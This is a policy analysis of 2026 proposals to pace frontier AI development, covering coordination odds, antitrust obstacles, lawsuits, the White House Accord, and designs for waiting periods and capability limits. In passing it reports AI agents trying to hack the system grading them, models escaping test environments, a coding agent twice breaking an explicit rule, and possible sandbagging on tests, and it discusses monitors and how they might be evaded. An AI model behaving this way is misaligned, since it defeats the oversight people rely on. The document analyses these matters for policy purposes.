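Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did the same protected the company from falling behind, but such a condition lets any one rival block the slowdown. If six companies decide independently and each has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all six join is only 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

The chance improves a great deal if the agreement can start without everyone:

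| Members needed | Each joins with probability 0.9 | Each joins with probability 0.8 | Each joins with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 53% | 26% | 12% |
| At least five | 89% | 66% | 42% |
| At least four | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. A frightening incident might persuade all six to join at once, and one prominent refusal might discourage the others. A company can also demand special terms if it knows the agreement can't start without it. Once the agreement starts, its members have to stay in it. If each of the six has a 90% chance of staying each year, independent of the others, the chance that all six remain is 53% after one year and 28% after two.

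A smaller group can delay the frontier only by about as long as its lead over the best outsider. Suppose five companies are three months ahead of the sixth and halve their speed, while the sixth continues at full speed. The sixth catches up after six months. By then the five have made only as much progress as they would otherwise have made in three months, so they have delayed the frontier by three months. Stopping completely would delay it by the same amount, because the sixth would catch up after three months. Once the outsider catches up, the members must speed up again or let it take the lead. The delay might be longer if the outsider depends on copying the members' models, since it would then slow down too.

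Three months would be more than enough for security repairs like OpenAI's in September, but would help much less with research problems that may take years. Some cooperation doesn't depend on a lead. For example, if two companies warn each other about how their models have escaped from test environments, both are safer whether or not a third joins them.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies issued a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

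The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. According to the article, the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but had not asked for a stop or a pause.

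People with quite different views could sign such a request. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity can survive only if it coordinates to slow the race. Danny Sawyer of Google, in a comment reported by The Decoder, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement mainly because it established common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

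Common knowledge of this kind matters if the race is a coordination game. If a company suspects its rivals would never slow down, it has some reason to reconsider when those rivals' chief scientists publicly ask for a way to do so. But the signatories did not commit their employers to anything or agree on when anyone should use the tools.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei published a plan. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that the swarm of agents behind the Hugging Face attack had tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, if equally misaligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

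He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. If developers used the time for alignment, he thought, an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

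In the plan's first step, each frontier company admits embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not insist on that order. He expected some parts of the second step to need government support for legal reasons, and he asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

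*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed "variations" of the proposal within hours. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed federal safety standards but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and cited Meta's own delay of its Muse model, ETV Bharat reported.

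The executives who agreed with Amodei endorsed the general idea of slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI made a narrower promise to admit evaluators, which would help outsiders check a limit on speed but would not set one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, but he did not announce a joint limit on speed. The main pauses and delays of 2026, including Anthropic's postponement of its next model, were decisions by individual companies.

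### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts interpret this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects on the market. Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output in this category. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

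Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement between AI companies as a limit on the quality or pace of production. Companies that agree to delay their models may sell as much access as before, but their customers get older models than competition would have given them. The US Justice Department made a similar claim in 1969, when it sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

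If a court decides that the agreement's only purpose is to restrict output, a good motive will probably not make it legal. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their pay. The lawyers argued that higher pay would improve their clients' representation, but the Court still found the boycott illegal per se.

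Safety may not be much of a defense under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing a gain in safety against a loss of competition, and warns that accepting safety as an excuse would invite excuses based on many other social goals.

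This is a serious problem for pacing, because Amodei's case for it rests on the claim that unrestrained competition is dangerous. The companies would have a better chance if they could show that an agreement improves competition, for example by creating a trusted safety standard that helps customers compare products. Holland & Knight advises that a court would treat companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable very differently from companies that agree to slow down together. Joint research is legally safer, but it doesn't commit the companies to slowing down.

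### What the law already allows

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, which Holland & Knight calls partial. Courts must judge such ventures under the rule of reason, and members who notify the government in time are generally liable only for actual losses instead of three times that amount. Companies could use the Act to study alignment together. But it generally does not protect agreements that restrict members' separate research, so it would do little to protect a limit on how fast each company develops its own models.

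The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, also said in a 2014 statement that companies may normally share technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. Warnings about how AI agents break out of test environments seem similar to this kind of information. But according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement does not necessarily settle whether companies can coordinate on the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing.

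A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew a 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, treat the two events as evidence of both the value and the limits of such guidance. A letter also doesn't stop customers from suing. A letter would therefore suit a joint testing programme better than a slowdown in which companies risk their market position.

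The two agencies are also revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, the Chamber asked antitrust experts about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety under existing law. Another preferred regulation that applies before a model causes harm, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives would not keep people safe. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks that existing routes leave more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

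Only Congress could both make an agreement on pace clearly legal and block private suits. Even then, Holland & Knight notes, the companies would face other legal risks, including their directors' duties to shareholders, trade secret rules, and state and foreign laws.

### The consumers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and argue that this reduces the value of what customers pay for. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, and they hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

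The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, executives will have a reason to avoid discussing pacing in public, or even asking whether it is legal.

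The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down and do not claim that the companies are lying about the danger, but they object to companies slowing down jointly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They think each company should make its own product safe and answer for it separately. This doesn't address the problem that a company slowing down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. It would be a good answer if each company's caution protected its own customers and did little harm to its business.

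To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies reached an agreement. Rivals may independently decide to do the same thing, and endorsing an idea on social media is not clearly an agreement to carry it out. The companies can also argue that Anthropic later announced its own delay and OpenAI did not promise to match it. Evidence from the private safety talks could help the plaintiffs if it shows that the companies discussed release dates or training plans.

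As of the latest reports, no court has decided these questions. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, a private procedure for settling disputes. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 27 October 2026) reported that the plaintiffs opposed both moves. The judge has since refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). That ruling concerns who stays in the case, not whether the companies made an agreement or broke the law.

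On 12 November, several nonprofits sued all four companies and Meta in a California state court, asking a judge to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports the nonprofits' argument that the companies have no realistic way to prevent the catastrophes their own executives predict. If the nonprofits won, the companies would slow down under a court order rather than by agreement, which would avoid most of the antitrust problem.

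### The administration's answer

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, responded to the idea of an exemption within three days. He told an audience at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that he was giving his personal opinion and that he did not name Anthropic. At another event he called the pairing of these requests "moat-digging", meaning that established companies would be protecting themselves from challengers.

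Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging about cooperation, though not about an exemption. He suggested that existing law already allowed some coordination on safety, pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement, and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Mondaq adds that the department was reportedly considering updated guidance.

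*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that the companies were still seeking an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and had approached both Congress and federal regulators. The exemption they wanted was broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies resisted, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Trump dismissed the idea that AI might take over the world or destroy humanity as a "HOAX", so the White House seems unlikely to campaign for an exemption on safety grounds.

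Officials and companies were partly talking about different things. Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, and Woodward and Kanter would probably agree. None of them said that rivals could legally agree on how fast to develop AI. The offer of a meeting might help companies exchange warnings, but it gives little protection to those that want to set a common speed.

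### Whether pacing protects the incumbents

The consumers fear that the largest companies will stop competing with one another, while smaller rivals fear that those companies will shut out everyone else. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that rules for such an important technology can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* raised a similar objection on China's behalf, calling the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

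A speed limit that applied only to the four largest companies would give Cohere a chance to catch up, but smaller companies would be worse off if the leaders turned their private standards into requirements for everyone. If a safety certificate cost $10 million for each new model, that would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 5% for one that earns $200 million. The leaders would also benefit from an agreement that kept them in the same order, even if each sincerely wanted to slow down for safety, so critics can object to such an agreement without proving bad faith.

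The companies could reduce these dangers by limiting what they cooperate on. Mondaq recommends that they define any collaboration narrowly, restrict exchanges of commercially sensitive information, keep making their own decisions and check whether the arrangement shuts out competitors. They could, for example, let any developer join on the same terms and require costly tests only for models above a stated capability level. An independent body could pass on warnings about dangerous behaviour without disclosing prices, customers or release plans. If the agreement had an expiry date, the members would have to justify renewing it.

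These precautions largely answer the incumbency objection for shared tests and incident reports. They work less well for pacing, because an agreement to slow down requires companies to give up some of their independent decisions. One expert who replied to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A private limit on speed would be especially hard to distinguish from such a standard. Outsiders would have to trust the companies to choose a limit that the danger justifies and to lift it when the danger has passed. A public authority could instead set the limit after hearing from the smaller companies, but the largest developers would still lobby over where to put the threshold.

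## Government oversight and legal limits on pace

A government can bind every developer in its territory at once, including those that see no need to slow down. While Anthropic was delaying training of its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had no obligation to wait, but a law could have held both companies to the same rule without most of the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

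A government's mildest option is to inspect developers and make them disclose what they know about their models. With stronger powers, it can keep a dangerous model off the market or stop a company from training it. Power over sales alone is not enough in a race to AGI, because a developer can use a model to build the next one without selling it.

### Inspectors inside the companies

An external auditor periodically checks whether a company's controls work as the company describes them. An embedded evaluator stays inside the company and can also assess whether those controls are good enough. For example, if a company reports that it monitors every AI agent in its research cluster, an auditor might compare a sample of the agents' activity with the monitoring records. An evaluator with an employee's access could also read internal discussion of past failures and ask engineers how they would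 get around the monitors.

Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit such evaluators. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reported that the evaluators would check whether a company's safety practices and risk controls are adequate and work as described.

Anthropic has begun to give evaluators the access it promised. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to its new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI made the same promise, but Mowshowitz noted that neither company has yet given evaluators all the access it offered.

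An evaluator's influence also depends on who receives the findings. METR publishes its findings, except for what the company redacts. Auditors under the White House Accord will report to a committee of the company's board. Neither arrangement requires anyone to warn a public official, and no evaluator can order a training run to stop.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. This is an old problem in accounting. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect the auditors. AI evaluators also have reasons to be lenient, because they need the companies' permission for access and may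 later want to work for them. A law could reduce this pressure by having a public agency license the evaluators, assign them to companies, guarantee their access and receive urgent warnings directly.

Even good inspectors may be too slow to keep up with AI development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht points out that some bills in Congress rely on regular reports, and asks what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. He also warns that if AI systems rapidly build their own successors, embedded evaluators may find it hard to tell whether the work is safe. Inspection can reveal that development has become too fast to supervise, but someone else must then have the power to slow it down.

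### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the one-page accord. Each company agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the models. An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems. An external auditor or evaluator will independently assess the controls. A committee of independent directors will receive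 the findings and make sure the company acts on them.

The Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and the courts cannot enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Auditors check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls if they worked as it intended.

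On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quote the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
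| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these deadlines had passed when the White House announced them, so the agreement could not yet count as carried out. The commitments also differ in strength. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting on time, and they need only announce a timeline for the technical controls by the end of December. The published commitments include no date by which those controls must work.

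The Accord still got Meta and Nvidia to accept outside assessment, which Amodei's essay had not done. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to admit evaluators, accepted it too. The Accord's final lines also allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But it does not limit how fast a company can train its next model.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is about Anthropic's own rules, but its comparison also applies to government limits. One of the software blogger's coding agents twice did something that a rule in capital letters forbade. The blogger concluded that a written rule is only a request unless something in the system makes it impossible to break.

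### What existing laws can stop

Current laws are binding, but few of them can stop a dangerous model, and none of those discussed here can directly stop its training.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A company may include a commitment to pause in its framework, but the law does not require one. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. A $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

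This gives companies a reason to promise the state very little. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that a company will write one document to comply with the law and use another "for real" if it needs to.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours. The final law dropped an earlier version's ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither state can order a developer to stop training.

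The European Union has more power. Its AI Act treats a general-purpose model as potentially posing a *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion in the example above.

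However, these powers mainly concern models that reach the European market, and the Act generally exempts research and development before that point. If a model were banned, the company could give up its European customers and use the model in American data centres to build its successor. Losing those sales might make the company more careful, but the ban would not require it to slow its research.

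| Measure | Can it keep a model off the market? | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU | Not directly |
| Amodei's proposed federal law | Yes, under stated conditions | Yes, under stated conditions |

### Amodei's five principles

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a requirement that safety keep up with capability. He had praised the White House Accord but argued that one company breaking a voluntary promise would be enough to endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported.

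Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally and releasing it, which would close the gap left by laws that apply only once a product is released. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the government could block models it considered unsafe.

Mowshowitz supports both requirements but doubts they would have much effect as described. The major companies already test their models and let outsiders test them. He can't see how to write a rule for risk reports that an unwilling company, such as xAI or Meta, couldn't easily game, or that Anthropic couldn't easily game if it chose to. A dishonest report might at least look suspicious, but somebody would need the authority to reject it and a standard for doing so.

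The fifth principle is meant to supply that authority. If a model's capabilities passed a set threshold without a matching improvement in safeguards, the government could block its training or use. For example, a law might bar a company from training a model that is better at escaping until it shows that its monitors catch 99% of escape attempts. The government would have to decide which attempts to count, and whether a model with information about the test was hiding its capabilities.

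Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas of frontier safety. AI companies would remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, and complying with the new rules would not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he would let federal law override state law on everyday matters such as content labels and deepfakes. Both also think liability alone cannot ensure safety.

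### How a waiting period would work

Amodei thinks no AI company should attempt full recursive self-improvement, in which people play no part, and calls it "dangerous and ill-advised". He proposes that a developer that trains a substantially more capable frontier model should have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He does not want to ban all use of AI in AI research, which companies already rely on.

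A wait would matter more as development accelerated. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research. The first generation takes six months to build, the second takes three, then 1.5, 0.75 and so on. After *n* generations, the total time is

12 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months.

This total never quite reaches 12, so every generation, however many there are, would arrive within a year. If the law adds two months to each generation, the total becomes

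12 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + 2*n* months.

The sixth generation is then ready after 23.8 months and the seventh after 25.9, so only six arrive by month 24. Only four would arrive by then with a 90-day wait, and 26 would with Anthropic's 14-day wait.

This calculation assumes that capability research stops during each wait. Under Amodei's proposal it would not have to stop, because researchers could carry on with the last model that had completed its wait. In the same illustration, the first generation finishes training in month 6 and waits until month 8. During those two months, researchers without its help complete a third of the work on the second generation. With its help, they complete the rest by month 10, and the second generation may be used from month 12. Continuing in this way gives quite different dates:

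| Generation | Ready for use with no wait | Two-month wait, research stops | Two-month wait, research continues with older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 6 | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| Second | Month 9 | Month 13 | Month 12 |
| Third | Month 10.5 | Month 16.5 | Month 14.5 |
| Fourth | Month 11.3 | Month 19.3 | Month 16 |
| Fifth | Month 11.6 | Month 21.6 | Month 17 |
| Sixth | Month 11.8 | Month 23.8 | Month 17.8 |

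If research continues, the wait only delays the acceleration. The gaps between generations still shrink from four months to less than one, and by the fourth generation, older models are fast enough to finish a new one before its predecessor's wait ends. Lawmakers could prevent this by forbidding a developer to finish training a more capable model while the previous one is still waiting. New generations could then arrive at most once every two months, however fast research became.

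Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar conclusion using a much more detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They too argue that the delay would be short because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, but Gould and Bostock think his current proposals would not do so. Their figures depend on a forecast of how quickly AI will improve itself, but research could continue during the wait whether or not that forecast is right.

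If only a *substantially* more capable model has to wait, a developer could avoid the rule by improving its model in many small steps. To prevent this, a regulator could measure progress from the last model that completed a wait, so that small gains add up. A developer could instead save up its improvements and make fewer, larger jumps, which would give evaluators more time between models but more unfamiliar behaviour to examine in each.

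What developers do during a delay matters as much as how long it lasts. During its six-week delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The count is the company's own and does not show how serious the issues were. Research into why a model deceives its developers may take much longer than such repairs, so the agency's power to extend the wait could matter more than the first 60 days.

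### OpenAI's limit relative to people

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The wait Amodei proposes would limit how quickly AI improves, while Altman and Brockman want to limit how far it gets ahead of people.

They argue that solving alignment would not be enough, because people could still lose control of a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The limit could rise as safety methods became more reliable and people became more capable. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman admitting that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". He expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress first, and thinks society will then have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

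Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI proposes that the first test should cover *monitorability*, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because it has found that models become harder to monitor as they improve. The test would be useful even if nobody can yet prove that a model is aligned, since a company could fail because it could no longer tell what its model was doing.

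OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. InfoCom reports that Pachocki recognises that perplexity results are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within its perplexity limit but become much more capable by spending longer on each problem.

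A limit relative to people is also hard to define. An AI may be far better than any person at mathematics but worse at planning over several years, so a single average could hide a dangerous strength. The limit also depends on whether "people" includes people who use AI. If it does, each new AI tool raises human capability, and the limit could rise as fast as AI improves. If it does not, today's systems may already exceed the limit in some subjects.

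The essay leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. OpenAI's earlier *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports. Without an enforcer, the November proposal amounts to another set of shared standards that companies would be free to interpret differently. An enforced limit would complement Amodei's wait, because people could use the wait to study a model and the limit to decide when to refuse the next one.

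### Limits on computing power, and blunter measures

A government could also limit the resources that go into AI research. Developers divide their computing power between improving models and running them for customers (*inference*). Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more of its computing power from research to inference. Leicht reports some enthusiasm for such limits, because computing power is easy to measure, but thinks developers could get around them easily. Reinforcement learning, for example, requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks, which can look much like serving customers in a data centre even though it improves the model.

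Leicht would combine safety tests with limits on resources and speed. He also distinguishes pacing from safety legislation. Someone could want strict safety rules at any speed of development, or could oppose most safety rules but want slower progress so that companies can fix their software and legislators can pass a bill before the models it covers are out of date.

Leicht also makes a case for pacing that supporters of fast development might accept. He argues that they have the most to fear from a sudden crackdown in which a frightened government takes control of the industry, and that slower progress makes this less likely. If a crisis came before anyone had prepared a workable system, he expects politicians to shut down one or two laboratories, ban new models, direct all computing power to customers, or summon the chief executives and forbid recursive self-improvement. Some of these measures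 might slow the race, but a ban on new releases alone could leave the most dangerous internal research untouched.

### The administration's position

The Trump administration prefers voluntary safeguards to new rules on pace. On the day of the Accord, Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House's 2026 legislative framework, which is still a proposal, would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

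Trump argues mainly that strict rules would slow the United States and let China take the lead. He also dismisses the idea that AI could take over the world. If he is right about the danger, slowing down would give up economic and military advantages for very little benefit. The Accord makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that earns public trust.

Practical arguments also support this approach. The administration persuaded six rival companies to sign a common document in one day, and within ten weeks had dates for most of its provisions. Congress would probably have taken longer. Voluntary standards are easier to change when a test turns out to be useless, and a single national standard would spare developers from following fifty different ones. The administration has not ruled out legislation either, since the Accord allows for it.

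The approach is weakest where a company's caution would cause it to fall behind rivals. A company has good commercial reasons to prevent its models from attacking customers, and auditors can help it do so, but it has much less reason to accept a two-month delay that its rivals can ignore. Overriding state laws without strong federal rules would also remove the few binding requirements that exist.

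A new Congress with a Democratic majority may be more willing to act in 2027, as Punto Informatico notes, but Trump could veto its bills. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a law on pacing would need either his support or that of many Republicans.

### Objections to binding limits

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accused Amodei of writing at length about controlling AI while ignoring who would control the regulators. In a comment reported by Freedom Bunker, he called the plan "Skynet with a press office". An agency that can delay any model could be incompetent or favour companies close to the government. It might also keep extending the wait because people would blame it for a disaster but not for a delay.

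Congress could limit this danger in the law itself. The first 60 days of delay could apply automatically to everyone, leaving no room for favours. To extend the delay, the agency would have to publish evidence and its reasons, and a court could review the decision quickly. An agency that could only delay models would not gain the ability to use them. These limits would not stop an administration determined to abuse its power, but without a law the same officials could act in an emergency with fewer rules to restrain them. Company executives, whom the public did not choose, would otherwise make these decisions.

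Le Pogam also thinks that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. This objection applies more to licences and tests, which every new frontier developer would have to pay for, than to the wait. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, followers are exempt until they catch up. Suppose the leader's new model doubles the speed of its research. A 60-day wait then sets the leader back by about 30 days for each generation, while a follower three months behind loses nothing. The gap would close after three generations, an outcome an incumbent is unlikely to want. A smaller lead would also leave the leader less time for safety work, so lawmakers might do better to apply the wait to everyone above a fixed level of capability.

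Other critics think Amodei's limits are far too weak. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts doubt the proposal would stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects even a pause, because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, wants the technology's benefits, and believes that safe development is possible. Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of rivals rather than confidence in the technology.

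A permanent ban is a better response to the danger if nobody can control superintelligence. But it would forbid a system that does not yet exist, so officials would have to recognise the threshold before a developer crossed it, and they would still need limits on training to leave a margin for error. Amodei's framework could be a step towards stronger controls, because it would create inspectors and an agency able to extend a wait or block a training run. But if it were adopted, politicians might believe they had dealt with the problem when they had gained only four months.

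### Losing ground to China

The objection that a law would let China catch up is the hardest to answer by redrafting the law, because American law does not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind American ones. To protect the American lead, he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres, and guard model weights and research secrets. He also wants a crackdown on *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to tighten control of chips and equipment by passing the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act.

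Leicht thinks the American lead is large enough that Congress and the administration may soon accept some limits, with or without a deal. Mowshowitz considers the lead even more secure than Amodei does, because a country that catches up by following others may not advance the frontier much once it reaches it.

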